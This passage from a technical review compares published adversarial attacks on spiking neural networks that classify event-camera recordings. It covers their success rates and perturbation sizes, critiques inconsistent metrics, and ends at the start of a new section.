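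Without an attack, the networks had an accuracy of 92.04% on the gesture dataset and 95% on N-MNIST. The frame attack reduced accuracy to 9.85% and 8%, and the corner and dash attacks reduced it to 0% on both datasets. Accuracy was at most 7.95% under the filter-aware dash attack.

Hands and digits usually appear near the middle of the picture, so these patterns barely overlap with them. The patterns probably work because a filled pixel is far more active than a normal one. An average pixel in an N-MNIST recording sends about 3.6 events, but a pixel filled for the whole recording would send 120 on a grid with 60 bins. This high activity also makes filled pixels easy to find, and a simple noise filter can remove them.

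Marchisio and colleagues do not give the number of added events, but their patterns are simple enough to allow an estimate. On a digit grid with 60 bins, the frame covers 132 pixels, or 15,840 cells, which is nearly four times the number of events in an average recording. A dash covers only 240 cells, about as many as the best gradient attacks change. The real number may be higher because the published pseudocode never removes failed dashes and because more time steps mean more cells.

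Their fifth attack, the sparse attack, does use gradients. It adds a perturbation to selected time steps and adjusts it to minimise −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Accuracy fell to 15.15% on the gestures and 4% on N-MNIST. If the samples misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified, the attack's success rates were about 84% and 96%.

Marchisio and colleagues considered the sparse attack the stealthiest of the five because they saw no significant changes in pictures of the attacked samples. When Büchel and colleagues ran it on their own networks, however, it changed a median of about 32,300 of the 138,720 cells in a digit recording and 227,343 of the 655,360 cells in a gesture slice. They suspect this happened because the attack doesn't round or limit the cell values. If so, both descriptions could be right, because L0 is the number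 of cells changed by any amount, including fractions too small to see in a picture. A camera couldn't produce those fractional changes, though, because it sends only whole events.

### How SpikeFool finds a small change

Büchel and colleagues designed SpikeFool to change as few events as possible. It adapts SparseFool, an attack that fools image classifiers by changing a few pixels and that relies on an older method, DeepFool.

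DeepFool looks for the nearest point at which the network changes its answer. Write g(x) for the score of the current class minus the score of a rival class. The answer changes when g falls below zero. Near the current input, g is roughly linear, so a change r to the input gives

g(x + r) ≈ g(x) + w · r

where w is the gradient of g. The shortest change that brings this approximation to zero is

r = −g(x) · w / ‖w‖²

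This step is perpendicular to the approximate decision boundary. The real boundary is curved, so DeepFool recomputes the gradient and repeats the step until the network's predicted class changes.

A DeepFool step changes almost every cell slightly, which is useless on event data. SparseFool therefore passes the approximate boundary to a linear solver, which tries to reach it by changing few cells. The solver starts with the cell that has the largest gradient and changes it as far as the limits allow. If that does not reach the boundary, it continues with the cell that has the next largest gradient. The limits are 0 and 255 for photographs. Büchel and colleagues set them to 0 and 1 for binary grids and round the result to whole events after every iteration.

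For example, suppose that the gap g is 1 and that two empty cells, A and B, have gradients of −0.8 and −0.6. The DeepFool step would raise A by 0.8 and B by 0.6. The solver starts with A, which would have to rise to 1.25 to close the gap alone. The limit is 1, so A gains a full event and closes 0.8 of the gap. B then has to rise to only 0.33 to close the rest. Rounding turns this into one event at A and none at B, which leaves a gap of 0.2. In the next iteration, the solver would again raise B to 0.33 and rounding would return it to 0.

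The parameter λ helps with this problem by moving the solver's target beyond the boundary. With λ = 1 the target is on the boundary itself, and with λ = 2 it is twice as far away. In the example, λ = 2 would add events at both A and B in the first iteration, which would change the answer. Higher values generally change more events and raise the success rate slightly.

SpikeFool's most important addition to DeepFool is a minimum step size, η. DeepFool's steps become very small near the boundary because they are only meant to reach it. In a spiking network, a very small step may not push any neuron over its threshold, so the spike counts stay the same and the search stalls. SpikeFool therefore enlarges any step smaller than η. The attack succeeded on 12.9% of 100 N-MNIST samples without this minimum, and on 99.53% of a larger set with η = 0.2.

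### Success rates, sizes and times

Büchel and colleagues compared SpikeFool with the sparse attack and with the attack by Liang and colleagues, which samples events according to the size of their gradients. They used their own implementations of the other two attacks and tested each attack on 1,000 samples per dataset. The sizes and times in the table are medians.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Cells changed | Time per sample |
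|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | SpikeFool (η = 0.2, λ = 2) | 99.53% | 256 | 24.9 s |
| N-MNIST | SpikeFool (η = 0.5, λ = 2) | 99.88% | 272 | 12.0 s |
| N-MNIST | Liang and colleagues | 100% | 865 | 0.69 s |
| N-MNIST | Sparse attack | 74.41% | about 32,300 | 0.64 s |
| Gestures | SpikeFool (η = 0.1, λ = 1) | 97.61% | 116 | 2.9 s |
| Gestures | SpikeFool (η = 0.1, λ = 2) | 99.87% | 200 | 2.4 s |
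| Gestures | SpikeFool (η = 0.1, λ = 3) | 100% | 311 | 2.6 s |
| Gestures | Liang and colleagues | 99.77% | 1,345 | 0.53 s |
| Gestures | Sparse attack | 92.44% | 227,343 | 0.14 s |

SpikeFool changed between a twelfth and a third as many cells as Liang and colleagues' attack, but it was slower, taking 36 times as long on N-MNIST with η = 0.2. The delay would matter little to an attacker who edits stored recordings.

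Büchel and colleagues also adapted projected gradient descent in two ways. One version keeps a real-valued copy of the recording and rounds it, as described in the previous section. It succeeded on only 48.63% of the digits and 88.30% of the gestures. The other version treats each cell as a random draw and adjusts the probability of an event, averaging the gradient over ten draws. It succeeded on all the digits, with a median of 839 changed cells, and on 99.22% of the gestures, with a median of 303. On the gestures, it changed about as many cells as SpikeFool with λ = 3 but took around six times as long.

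These numbers come from one network per dataset. The digit network had a test accuracy of 85.05%, although spiking networks can reach 99% on N-MNIST. A network that misclassifies 15% of the clean digits may be easier to fool on the rest.

SpikeFool tends to insert small clusters of events in key parts of the picture. Büchel and colleagues believe this works better than scattered changes because the network is already robust to isolated noise. The added events also tend to come early in the recording, especially on N-MNIST. The researchers attribute this to the use of neurons without leak, in which the effect of an input does not fade, so an early event has more time to contribute to a spike. This tendency was weaker in the gesture network, which learned from the timing of events.

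Although the attack did not target a particular class, the network misclassified most gestures as "other gesture", the class of movements that the participants invented. It most often misclassified left-hand waves as clockwise circles with the left hand. On N-MNIST, no single wrong digit dominated the errors.

### Optimising every cell at once

SpikeFool chooses a few cells in each iteration, whereas *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2025) gives every cell a score and adjusts all the scores together. As in Yao and colleagues' attack, Gumbel-Softmax turns the scores into probabilities and a straight-through estimator carries the gradient back. The attack flips each cell whose probability exceeds 0.5.

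The attack minimises a weighted sum of three loss terms:

L = α₁ · max(0, Var(y) − r) + α₂ · N_w + α₃ · max(0, N_w − N_v + d)

The first term limits the size of the change. y is 1 for a flipped cell and 0 otherwise, and Var(y) is its variance over the grid. The allowance r starts at zero and grows when the search makes no progress. The second term, N_w, is the number of output spikes for the class that won before the attack, so minimising it weakens that class. In the third term, N_v is the spike count of the new winner and d is the margin by which it should win.

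The first term, which Raptis and Stratigopoulos call a spatiotemporal similarity loss, does not depend on where or when the changes occur. If a share p of the cells is flipped, the variance of y is p(1 − p), however those cells are arranged. For the tiny shares in these experiments, this is almost exactly p, so the term in effect counts the changed cells. Raptis and Stratigopoulos used the variance because the search converged faster with it.

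The attack succeeded on every sample that the networks had originally classified correctly: 69,369 recordings from N-MNIST, 1,304 from DVS Gesture and 9,921 from the Spiking Heidelberg Digits, a dataset of spoken English and German digits. The attack took an average of 2.3 seconds per sample for the handwritten digits, 2.5 seconds for the gestures and 9.8 seconds for the spoken digits.

These totals include the training data, since N-MNIST has only 10,000 test samples. With an accuracy of 86.36%, the gesture network would have classified about 225 of the 261 test samples correctly, so more than four fifths of the gestures in the experiment must have come from the training set. This probably didn't make the attack easier, because networks tend to be more confident about samples they have trained on. Still, the results differ from those in most other papers, which use only test samples.

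Raptis and Stratigopoulos report the size of the changes as a percentage of all the cells in the grid. The averages are 0.0305% for N-MNIST, 0.0018% for the gestures and 0.0585% for the spoken digits. With their 1 ms time steps, the grid has 693,600 cells for an N-MNIST recording, 47,513,600 for a 1.45-second gesture recording and 700,000 for a spoken digit. The averages therefore correspond to about 212 changed cells for N-MNIST, 855 for the gestures and 410 for the spoken digits.

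### Results on raw events

The attack by Yao and colleagues makes far more changes. It edits a list of raw events, using a second recording from the target class as a guide. They tested it against three networks on 100 correctly classified samples per dataset. Depending on the network, the attack produced the chosen wrong class for 53% to 79% of the N-MNIST samples and 53% to 87% of the gestures. It produced any wrong class for 92% to 100% and 82% to 91%, respectively. A version of FGSM for raw events, which used the same candidate positions, produced the chosen class for at most 16% of the samples on these two datasets.

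Much of the success of targeted attacks depends on the second recording. On one gesture network, the success rate was 86.67% with a recording from the target class, 22% to 32% with recordings from other classes, and 20.65% without a second recording. The attack therefore works partly by mixing in a real example of the target gesture. The effect was smaller for one N-MNIST network, where the success rate fell from 78.57% to between 61% and 64% when the second recording came from another class.

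The attack changed the recordings a lot. It raised the average number of events in an N-MNIST recording from 3,900 to 5,300, with an L0 distance of 3,800 between the original and altered versions. For the gestures, the event count rose from 319,000 to 451,000, with an L0 distance of 346,000. In both cases, the number of changed positions is about the same as the number of events in the original. Yao and colleagues emphasise a lower figure, the share of events added or removed, which was 12% to 19% of the altered recording. Their L0 also counts events whose polarity was reversed, which may explain part of the difference.

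They also tried the attack on Spikformer, a larger type of spiking network, using event versions of the ImageNet and Caltech-101 photograph collections. Success rates were between 57% and 66%, and changed little whether the network grouped the events into 16, 32 or 64 frames.

Du and colleagues tested their attack at different latency settings on N-MNIST, CIFAR10-DVS, an event version of Caltech-101 and the gesture dataset. The attack succeeded more often than existing methods, but that alone does not mean it made smaller changes to the input.

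Yao and colleagues' experiments also put SpikeFool's nearly perfect results in doubt. They ran it on binary grids against two deeper networks and counted any wrong class as a success. It succeeded on 85% and 71% of the N-MNIST samples, and on 60% and 42% of the gestures. Liang and colleagues' attack succeeded on at least 97% in all four cases. Yao and colleagues observed that SpikeFool's gradients often vanished, which η should prevent. A suitable η depends on the network, so better tuning might have helped.

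### Several attacks on the same networks

*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* compares four attacks directly by running them on the same network and the same data. One is the paper's own Sparse Dynamic Attack, described in the previous section, which uses the gradient to shortlist cells and then tests each one by flipping it.

Once the network makes a mistake, the attack removes unnecessary changes. It sorts the changes by how much each one affected the loss when tested, then uses a binary search to find the largest number of the weakest changes it can undo without restoring the right answer. With 500 changes, this takes only about nine runs of the network. The search assumes that if undoing some of the weakest changes restores the right answer, undoing more will too. This isn't guaranteed, because changes can interact, so the result may not be the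 smallest possible. On CIFAR10-DVS, the removal step lowered the median number of changed cells from 389.5 to 351.5.

Lun and colleagues divided each recording into 10 frames with binary cells. For each dataset, they selected 100 test samples that the network classified correctly, and counted an attack as failed if it had not succeeded after 500 iterations. Each table entry gives the success rate and the median number of changed cells.

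| Attack | N-MNIST | Gestures | CIFAR10-DVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Dynamic Attack | 100%, 171 | 100%, 770 | 100%, 303 |
| SpikeFool | 97%, 356 | 69%, 1,908 | 100%, 491 |
| Liang and colleagues | 91%, 1,162 | 100%, 7,587 | 100%, 2,191 |
| GSAttack (Yao and colleagues) | 91%, 2,905 | 71%, 8,522 | 65%, 8,741 |

The Sparse Dynamic Attack had the smallest median number of changed cells on all three datasets and never failed. But some samples needed far more changes, so the average on the gestures was 1,732, more than twice the median. When Lun and colleagues allowed fewer than 200 changes, the attack succeeded on only 21% of the gestures, although SpikeFool succeeded on no more than 3%. With a limit of 800, the Sparse Dynamic Attack succeeded on 52%.

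On the gesture recordings, SpikeFool succeeded on 99.87% of samples with a median of 200 changes in Büchel and colleagues' test, but on 69% with a median of 1,908 in Lun and colleagues' test. Lun and colleagues used a more accurate network (95.14%, against 84.2%) and divided each recording into 10 frames, whereas Büchel and colleagues used 200 ms slices in 20 bins. Changing the network and data affected SpikeFool's results more than switching from SpikeFool to the Sparse Dynamic Attack did in Lun and colleagues' test.

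### Attacks that change fractions of events

Some of the highest success rates come from attacks that don't change whole events. *Spike-PTSD* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second goal, concerning neurons inside the network, to the usual attack loss. The idea comes from the abnormally high and low activity of some brain regions in post-traumatic stress disorder. To cause any wrong answer, the attack tries to silence the neurons in one hidden layer that fire more than average. To cause a particular answer, it first identifies neurons that fire when the network predicts that class, then tries to make them fire in every time step.

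Jin and colleagues tested two networks on each of three event datasets. When any wrong answer counted as success, their attack succeeded on more than 99% of the samples in five of the six cases and on 72.34% in the other, an N-MNIST network. By the same measure, three earlier ways of computing the gradient, combined with ordinary PGD, reached 51% to 89% on CIFAR10-DVS and the gesture dataset, but only about 2% on N-MNIST. When the network had to output a chosen wrong class, their attack succeeded on 92% to nearly 100% of the samples.

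The difference on N-MNIST may be larger than it looks. Jin and colleagues define the success rate for untargeted attacks as the share of all samples the network gets wrong after the attack. This includes samples it would have got wrong without the attack, so some or all of the 2% may be ordinary errors.

Each value in the input frames could change by at most 2/255, or about 0.008, and any number of values could change. If the frames hold event counts, a count of 1 could rise only to 1.008, and rounding to whole events would cancel the entire perturbation. The results therefore show that the networks are very sensitive to small numerical changes in their input, but not that an attacker could fool them by adding or removing a few events. This limit also can't be usefully compared with an L0 count.

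### Why the published sizes are hard to compare

Raptis and Stratigopoulos conclude that their attack beats all earlier gradient attacks on every measure, including the size of the change. They took the numbers of changed cells for the earlier attacks from Büchel and colleagues and divided them by the size of the grid, rather than running those attacks themselves.

For N-MNIST, this gives 0.1845% for SpikeFool and 0.0305% for the new attack, a sixfold difference that comes mostly from the grids. SpikeFool changed 256 cells and the new attack changed about 212, or 17% fewer. But SpikeFool's grid has 138,720 cells, while the new attack's has 693,600 for the same 300 ms because its time steps are one-fifth as long.

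Even this comparison is between a median and an average. For the SpikeFool run with η = 0.5, Büchel and colleagues also give averages of 214 added and 7.6 removed events, or about 222 in total, which is within 5% of the new attack's 212.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos also used the wrong grid size for the gestures. They assumed 145 bins, or 4,751,360 cells, but SpikeFool's results come from 200 ms slices in 20 bins, or 655,360 cells. This makes SpikeFool's changes look about seven times smaller as a share of the grid than they were. The table shows the same results with different denominators.

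| Attack on the gestures | Success rate | Cells changed | Share of grid, as published in 2025 | Share of the attack's own grid | Cells changed per second of recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpikeFool, λ = 1 | 97.61% | 116 | 0.0024% | 0.0177% | 580 |
| SpikeFool, λ = 2 | 99.87% | 200 | 0.0042% | 0.0305% | 1,000 |
| SpikeFool, λ = 3 | 100% | 311 | 0.0065% | 0.0475% | 1,555 |
| Raptis and Stratigopoulos | 100% | about 855 | 0.0018% | 0.0018% | about 590 |

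The newer attack is 10 to 26 times as sparse as SpikeFool when sparsity is measured as the share of the correct grid that is changed, but it changes 2.7 to 7.4 times as many cells. Per second of recording, it is about as sparse as SpikeFool's sparsest setting and has a higher success rate.

The number of cells the newer attack changes is slightly uncertain, because the formula for perturbation size in Raptis and Stratigopoulos's paper has no factor for the two polarities, although their table of grid sizes does. If they applied the formula literally, the actual numbers would be half as large, about 106 for N-MNIST and 428 for the gestures. The newer attack would then change clearly fewer cells than SpikeFool on N-MNIST, but SpikeFool would still change fewer per gesture sample.

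The share of grid cells changed is a poor measure of how noticeable an attack is. Cutting every time bin into ten would make the share ten times smaller without changing any events. The Sparse Dynamic Attack changed 207 cells on average in an N-MNIST recording, almost the same number as Raptis and Stratigopoulos's attack. That was 0.9% of the grid for the Sparse Dynamic Attack, which used 10 time bins, and 0.03% for Raptis and Stratigopoulos's attack, which used 300.

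The changes are better measured against the number of events in the original recording. Yao and colleagues' gesture recordings had about 319,000 events each. At about six seconds per gesture, that is roughly 50,000 events per second. At that rate, SpikeFool's changes would equal 1.2% to 3.1% of the events in a 200 ms slice, and the newer attack's changes would equal 1.2% of the events in a 1.45-second recording.

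Plain event counts are also hard to compare, because the width of the bins affects how hard the attack is. Lun and colleagues needed far more changes on CIFAR10-DVS when they used more bins. SpikeFool changed a median of 903 events in its successful chip attacks. For those attacks, Büchel and colleagues divided the gesture slices into 100 bins instead of 20, though they also used a slightly different network. These results support Raptis and Stratigopoulos's argument that their finer grids made the task harder. Their 212 changes with 300 bins may well be a stronger result than 256 with 60.

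The running times have the same problem, because Raptis and Stratigopoulos divide them by the number of time steps. This gives 0.0017 seconds for their attack on the gestures and 0.0165 seconds for SpikeFool. The times per sample were almost the same, at 2.5 seconds for their attack and 2.4 seconds for SpikeFool, although their attack processed a longer recording.

A fair comparison would run every attack on the same trained networks, with the same samples, recording length and bins. Each attack would add or remove only whole events, have its settings tuned for each network, and get the same computing time. The comparison would report the success rate for a range of limits on the number of added and removed events, since a median alone doesn't show which samples need much larger changes. It should also give the limits as a share of the original events, so that readers can compare long and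 short recordings.

Lun and colleagues' test comes closest to a controlled comparison, since it uses the same networks, samples and bins for every attack and reports success under two limits. It has only 100 samples per dataset, so SpikeFool's 69% success rate on the gesture dataset has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Most of the gaps between the attacks' medians are too large to be due to chance. But Lun and colleagues also designed the winning attack, and they did not test the one by Raptis and Stratigopoulos.

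## Simulation experiments: moving events in time

An attacker can change whether a spiking neuron fires by moving events in time, without adding or removing any. For example, a neuron might have a leak factor of 0.5, so its potential halves in every bin, and a threshold of 1, with each event adding 0.7 to its potential. If two events from the same pixel arrive in bins 1 and 4, the first contribution has decayed to 0.0875 by bin 4. The potential peaks at 0.7875, and the neuron doesn't fire. If the attacker moves the first event to bin 3, its contribution is still 0.35 in bin 4, so the potential reaches 1.05 and the neuron fires.

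Conversely, if the original events were in bins 3 and 4, moving the earlier one to bin 1 would stop the neuron from firing.

### The spike-retiming attack

Yu and colleagues built an attack that only moves events in this way. Every event keeps its pixel and polarity, so each pixel sends as many positive and negative events as before. Each pixel can have at most one event of each polarity per bin, so an event can move only to a bin that was empty for that pixel and polarity or whose event has already moved. In the example, the event in bin 1 could move to bin 2 or 3, but not to bin 4.

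The attack works under one of three limits:

- The jitter limit caps how many bins any single event may move, but allows every event to move.
- The total-shift limit caps the sum of all the distances, measured in bins.
- The count limit caps the number of events that move, however far they go.

The attack has to choose among whole moves, which have no gradient. Yu and colleagues therefore give every event a score φ for each bin t it could go to, and turn the scores into probabilities:

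p(t) = exp(φ(t)/κ) / Σᵥ exp(φ(v)/κ)

where κ is a temperature, as in the Gumbel-Softmax attacks, but without the random numbers. A soft version of the recording then spreads each event over its possible bins. If the event in bin 1 has probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for bins 1, 2 and 3, the soft recording has half an event in bin 1, a fifth in bin 2 and three tenths in bin 3. No camera could produce this, but it has a useful gradient. A whole event adds 0.0875 to the potential in bin 4 if it sits in bin 1, 0.175 if it sits in bin 2 and 0.35 if it sits in bin 3, so the gradient favours bin 3.

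A second step, the strict projection, turns the probabilities into a recording that obeys the rules. It goes through the possible moves from most to least probable, making each one if the target bin is free and the limit allows it. Events it doesn't move stay where they were. The network receives this strict version in the forward pass, and the backward pass uses the gradient of the soft version. This is the straight-through idea from the earlier attacks, applied to moves. The attack repeats the cycle 20 times under the jitter limit and 40 times under the other two. Penalties discourage soft recordings that crowd several events into one bin or exceed the limit on average. The projection is greedy, so it may miss the best set of moves.

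The attack succeeds much more often when the search uses the strict version. When Yu and colleagues searched with the soft version alone, on a spiking network called VGGSNN and the gesture recordings, success fell from 98.5% to 84.3% on binary grids with a total-shift limit of 8,000 bins, and from 85.0% to 63.0% on integer grids with a jitter limit of three bins. The search had been optimising fractional events that the network would never receive. Under the total-shift limit, dropping the penalty for exceeding the limit lowered success even more, from 79.1% to 42.4% on integer grids with 16,000 bins allowed.

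### Results on binary grids

Yu and colleagues divided every recording into 10 bins and attacked only samples that the network had classified correctly. They used 1,000 digits, 100 recordings from CIFAR10-DVS and all the correctly classified gestures in the test set. The table shows success rates under the count limit on binary grids. The third network is a small convolutional network for N-MNIST. For the other two datasets, it is SpikingResformer, which also uses attention.

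| Dataset | Events moved | Share of events | ResNet18 | VGGSNN | Third network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 200 | 7.1% | 78.9% | 18.3% | 13.0% |
| N-MNIST | 300 | 10.7% | 100% | 81.8% | 53.1% |
| N-MNIST | 400 | 14.2% | 100% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Gestures | 1,000 | 0.6% | 27.7% | 55.8% | 43.8% |
| Gestures | 2,000 | 1.2% | 67.9% | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| Gestures | 4,000 | 2.45% | 98.5% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
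| CIFAR10-DVS | 1,000 | 1.0% | 26% | 25% | 52% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 2,000 | 1.9% | 42% | 46% | 92% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 4,000 | 3.84% | 80% | 73% | 100% |

In their abstract, Yu and colleagues claim over 90% success on the gestures with fewer than 2% of the events moved. At 2,000 moves, this holds for SpikingResformer but not for the other two networks. Under the same limits on the number of changes, the attack sometimes did better and sometimes worse than attacks that add and remove events.

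Success rates were even higher under the jitter limit. When every event could move by one bin, the attack succeeded on at least 98.9% of the digits, 92.1% of the gestures and all the CIFAR10-DVS samples. Forcing a particular wrong answer was much harder. With 4,000 moves on binary gesture grids, the attack produced one chosen class for 62.8% of the samples.

An "event" on a binary grid is a filled cell, which may stand for several camera events. If 4,000 moves are 2.45% of the total, an average gesture recording fills about 163,000 cells. That is about half the number of events in Yao and colleagues' gesture recordings, so a filled cell probably holds about two events. An attacker who edits the raw stream would have to move every event in a cell to empty it.

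The digit results are odd because Iyer and colleagues had shown that an ordinary network can classify N-MNIST from summed images, without timing information. The retiming attack leaves those sums unchanged, so it could not change such a network's answers. The spiking networks were about as accurate on clean digits, at over 99%, but the attack defeated them almost completely. They had evidently learned to rely on the motors' regular timing, although the digits can be recognised without it.

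Non-spiking networks share this weakness. Yu and colleagues also optimised attacks jointly against three spiking networks and their three non-spiking counterparts, using binary N-MNIST grids. With a total shift of at most 500 bins, the attack fooled the spiking networks on 28% to 51% of the samples and the non-spiking ones on 93% to 97%. When all three limits applied at once, two of the three spiking networks did worse than their counterparts. Yu and colleagues conclude that timing attacks exploit spiking dynamics more effectively, but these results don't support that as a general rule. Any network that processes the bins separately can be sensitive to which bin an event falls into.

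### Binary against integer grids

Integer grids held up better on the gestures. These are the success rates against VGGSNN:

| Limit | Binary grid | Integer grid |
|---|---|---|
| Every event may move one bin | 96.4% | 65.9% |
| Total shift of 8,000 bins | 98.5% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 moves | 55.8% | 21.6% |
| 2,000 moves | 87.2% | 40.7% |
| 4,000 moves | 98.9% | 67.4% |

The gap is more striking than it looks, because one move on an integer grid can shift several events. The published algorithm moves a cell's entire count at once and counts this as one move, even if the cell holds 20 events.

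Yu and colleagues offer three reasons for the difference. A network trained on binary grids learns from whether a cell is full or empty, and a move flips two cells completely. Counts tend to change more gradually from one bin to the next, so a shifted count looks more like a slightly different movement. The last reason concerns normalization, the step in which a network divides its internal values by their typical spread σ. For a change ΔX in the input, they derive a bound on the change ΔZ after normalization:

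‖ΔZ‖ ≤ (c · ‖W‖ / σ) · ‖ΔX‖

where W stands for the first layer's weights and c is a constant close to 1 for long recordings. Counts vary more than zeros and ones, so σ should be larger on an integer grid and the same ΔX should matter less.

This is plausible but not proven, because the formula gives an upper limit on the damage and doesn't imply a lower one. The argument also compares changes of equal size, but moving a cell that holds 20 events produces a much larger ΔX than moving a single event.

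The results on N-MNIST also fit the explanation poorly, because integer grids were harder to attack on only one of the three networks. With 300 moves, the attack succeeded against VGGSNN 81.8% of the time on binary grids and only 11.2% on integer grids. But the small convolutional network was slightly more vulnerable with integer grids (56.1%, against 53.1% with binary grids), and so was ResNet18 with 200 moves (86.1%, against 78.9%).

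Which grid is weaker may also depend on the number of bins. Yu and colleagues repeated the gesture experiment with 20, 30 and 40 bins. On binary grids, success with 4,000 moves fell from 98.9% with 10 bins to 48.0%, 23.0% and 13.3%. Finer bins spread the same events over more filled cells, so 4,000 moves affect a smaller share of them. On integer grids with 8,000 moves, success fell only from 95.9% with 10 bins to 81.7% with 40. The comparison isn't direct because the limits differ, but I would not expect doubling the limit to account for a gap between 13% and 82%. With 40 bins, the integer grid may well be weaker.

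### Moves that leave a summed frame unchanged

Retiming preserves each pixel's total event count but changes the counts in individual bins, so software that checks those counts could detect it. Dipu and colleagues looked for ways to move events that such a check cannot detect even in principle. In their setup, the network under attack and an "observer" use the same event stream. The network works with fine time bins, while the observer receives only frames made by summing those bins over coarser windows. The observer could be a second classifier or an attack detector.

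Suppose that the four bins in the opening example form one window. The window's count is 2 when the events are in bins 1 and 4, and it is still 2 when they are in bins 3 and 4. In general, moving an event within a window subtracts 1 from one term of the window's sum and adds 1 to another, so any number of such moves leaves the sum unchanged. A detector that receives only the frames would therefore flag attacked recordings exactly as often as clean ones, even if it used randomness.

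Their attack, Null, searches only among these moves. It ranks them by gain, the derivative at the destination minus the derivative at the origin. If we count only the effect on the potential in bin 4, moving the first event from bin 1 to bin 2 gains 0.0875, to bin 3 gains 0.2625, and to bin 4 gains 0.6125. The move to bin 4 is legal here because the fine bins hold counts and can take more than one event. Null makes moves with high gains until it reaches its limit, recomputing the gradient from time to time and moving no event twice.

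Dipu and colleagues divided each gesture recording into 160 fine bins and summed every eight bins into a window. They allowed Null to move up to 10% of the events and repeated the experiment with three separately trained copies of each network. As a control, they moved randomly chosen events by similar distances. For the two non-spiking networks, the control used exactly the same set of shifts as the attack.

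| Network | Spiking | Null | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | yes | 81.56% | 0.56% |
| SEW-ResNet, a deeper network with shortcut connections | yes | 34.06% | 0.82% |
| Transformer | no | 50.96% | 1.08% |
| Gated recurrent unit (GRU), which carries a memory from step to step | no | 98.67% | 2.21% |

The controls show that the attack's effect comes almost entirely from the choice of events, and that these networks tolerate random timing errors of this size quite well. The most vulnerable network is again a non-spiking one, and the two spiking networks differ by almost 50 points, so the type of neuron predicts little about vulnerability. In the runs against the two non-spiking networks, a separate classifier that used only the summed frames (93.81% clean accuracy) gave bit-for-bit identical outputs on the clean and attacked recordings.

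Dipu and colleagues checked whether the result depended on the greedy search by writing a second attack for the same set of moves, a constrained form of projected gradient descent that works with fractional events. For each pixel, polarity and window, it subtracts the average gradient so that each step adds as much as it removes. It then corrects any negative counts without changing the window's total, and converts the result to whole events at the end. With the same number of gradient computations, it succeeded on 84.50% of the gestures against the small convolutional network, about three points more than Null, so either search can find the harmful moves.

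### Adding observers

An attack that is invisible in one set of frames can show up in another. If a second observer groups the example's four bins into two windows of two, the original events give counts of 1 and 1, while the retimed events give 0 and 2. Dipu and colleagues call this observer-relative stealth, because whether an attack is hidden depends on the data each observer receives.

They measured the effect by summing the same attacked gestures over different windows. The change was zero with the original windows, 8.1% of the total event count with the window boundaries moved by one fine bin, and 13.7% with them moved by four. With the windows halved, it was 14.4%.

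Next they required the attack to stay hidden from several observers at once, each with its own set of windows. In one training run, Null succeeded on 74.9% of the gestures when only the original windows had to stay the same. (The 81.56% above is the average of three runs.) Success fell to 61.9% when a second set of windows, shifted by two fine bins, also had to stay the same, and to 37.2% with a third set shifted by four. Success against SEW-ResNet also fell, from 38.0% to 20.7%. Success against the GRU hardly fell, so extra observers are not a general defence.

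Attackers may also not need exact invisibility. Dipu and colleagues ran Yu and colleagues' attack on the same small convolutional network, with about 10% of the events moved. It succeeded on every sample but changed the summed frames by about 20% of the event count, as expected if nearly every moved event left one window and entered another. A detector calibrated on clean recordings still missed almost all of these attacks. Undetected successes made up 98.6% of the samples, compared with 79.9% for Null. The detector was no better than guessing on either attack, so these results are more evidence of a weak detector than of stealthy attacks. Still, a defender may fail to notice an attack even with the information needed to detect it.

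### Are the shifts within sensor noise?

Yu and colleagues argue that retiming is realistic because it "stays within the range of sensor timing uncertainty". Their paper gives the number of bins but not the bin width. If the 10 bins divide each recording evenly, a bin lasts about 30 ms for N-MNIST and about 600 ms for a six-second gesture.

The timing noise of event cameras is much smaller than a shift of one bin. Their real precision is worse than the one-microsecond resolution of their timestamps, but Lichtsteiner, Posch and Delbruck (2008), in *A 128×128 120 dB 15 μs Latency Asynchronous Temporal Contrast Vision Sensor*, reported sub-millisecond timing for a camera with as many pixels as the one that recorded the gestures. Even if the noise were a full millisecond, a shift of one bin would be about 30 times as large on the digits and 600 times as large on the gestures.

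An event near the edge of a bin can cross into the next one with a much smaller shift, so the comparison is a little unfair to the attack. An attacker limited to shifts of one millisecond could use only the events within a millisecond of one of the nine boundaries between the ten bins, which cover 18 ms of the recording. If events arrive evenly, that is 0.3% of the events in a gesture and 6% of those in a digit recording. The smallest limits that Yu and colleagues tested were 0.6% and 7.1%, respectively, and those attacks could choose any events. The claim of realism therefore fails by a wide margin for the gestures, although a weak version of the attack on the digits might fit within the noise.

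The best counterargument is that dim light can delay events. *Event Guided Depth Sensing* (2021) reports that the average delay between a brightness change and its event ranges from a few microseconds to hundreds of milliseconds, depending on the camera's settings, its manufacture and the light level. The upper end of that range is comparable to the shifts in the gesture experiments. But a delay that affects all events equally shifts the whole recording without changing the order or spacing of the events, unlike jitter, which is random variation in the timestamps. Delays do vary between pixels, for example when many events queue to leave the sensor, but nobody in this literature seems to have measured whether that variation approaches 600 ms. However, *Event-based Vision* (2019) reports that pixels still responded at about 300 Hz, or one cycle every 3.3 ms, after the light source had been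 dimmed by a factor of 1,000.

The direction of the shifts is also a problem. On the gesture data, Yu and colleagues' attack tended to move positive events later and negative events earlier, whereas random jitter would move both kinds in both directions. An attacker can't advance an event on a live camera, so to make some events early relative to the rest, they would have to delay all the others, by around 600 ms for a one-bin shift.

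Null's shifts are shorter than those of Yu and colleagues' attack but still large, averaging 179.5 ms on the gestures compared with 276.9 ms in the same test. When Dipu and colleagues limited every move to one fine bin, about 42 ms, the success rate fell from 75.7% to 34.7% against the small convolutional network but stayed at 98.7% against the GRU.

Only their N-MNIST experiments come close to the timing of a real sensor, with fine bins of 2 ms and windows of 20 ms. When 10% of the events were moved by one bin, the attack succeeded against the GRU on 48.1% of the samples. The spiking networks were far more resistant. Even when events could move anywhere within their 20 ms window, Null succeeded on 4.11% of the samples against the convolutional network and 1.45% against SEW-ResNet. A simpler spiking network without convolutions was more vulnerable, with a success rate of 23.12% and events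 moving by an average of 11 ms.

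## Simulation experiments: one perturbation for every input

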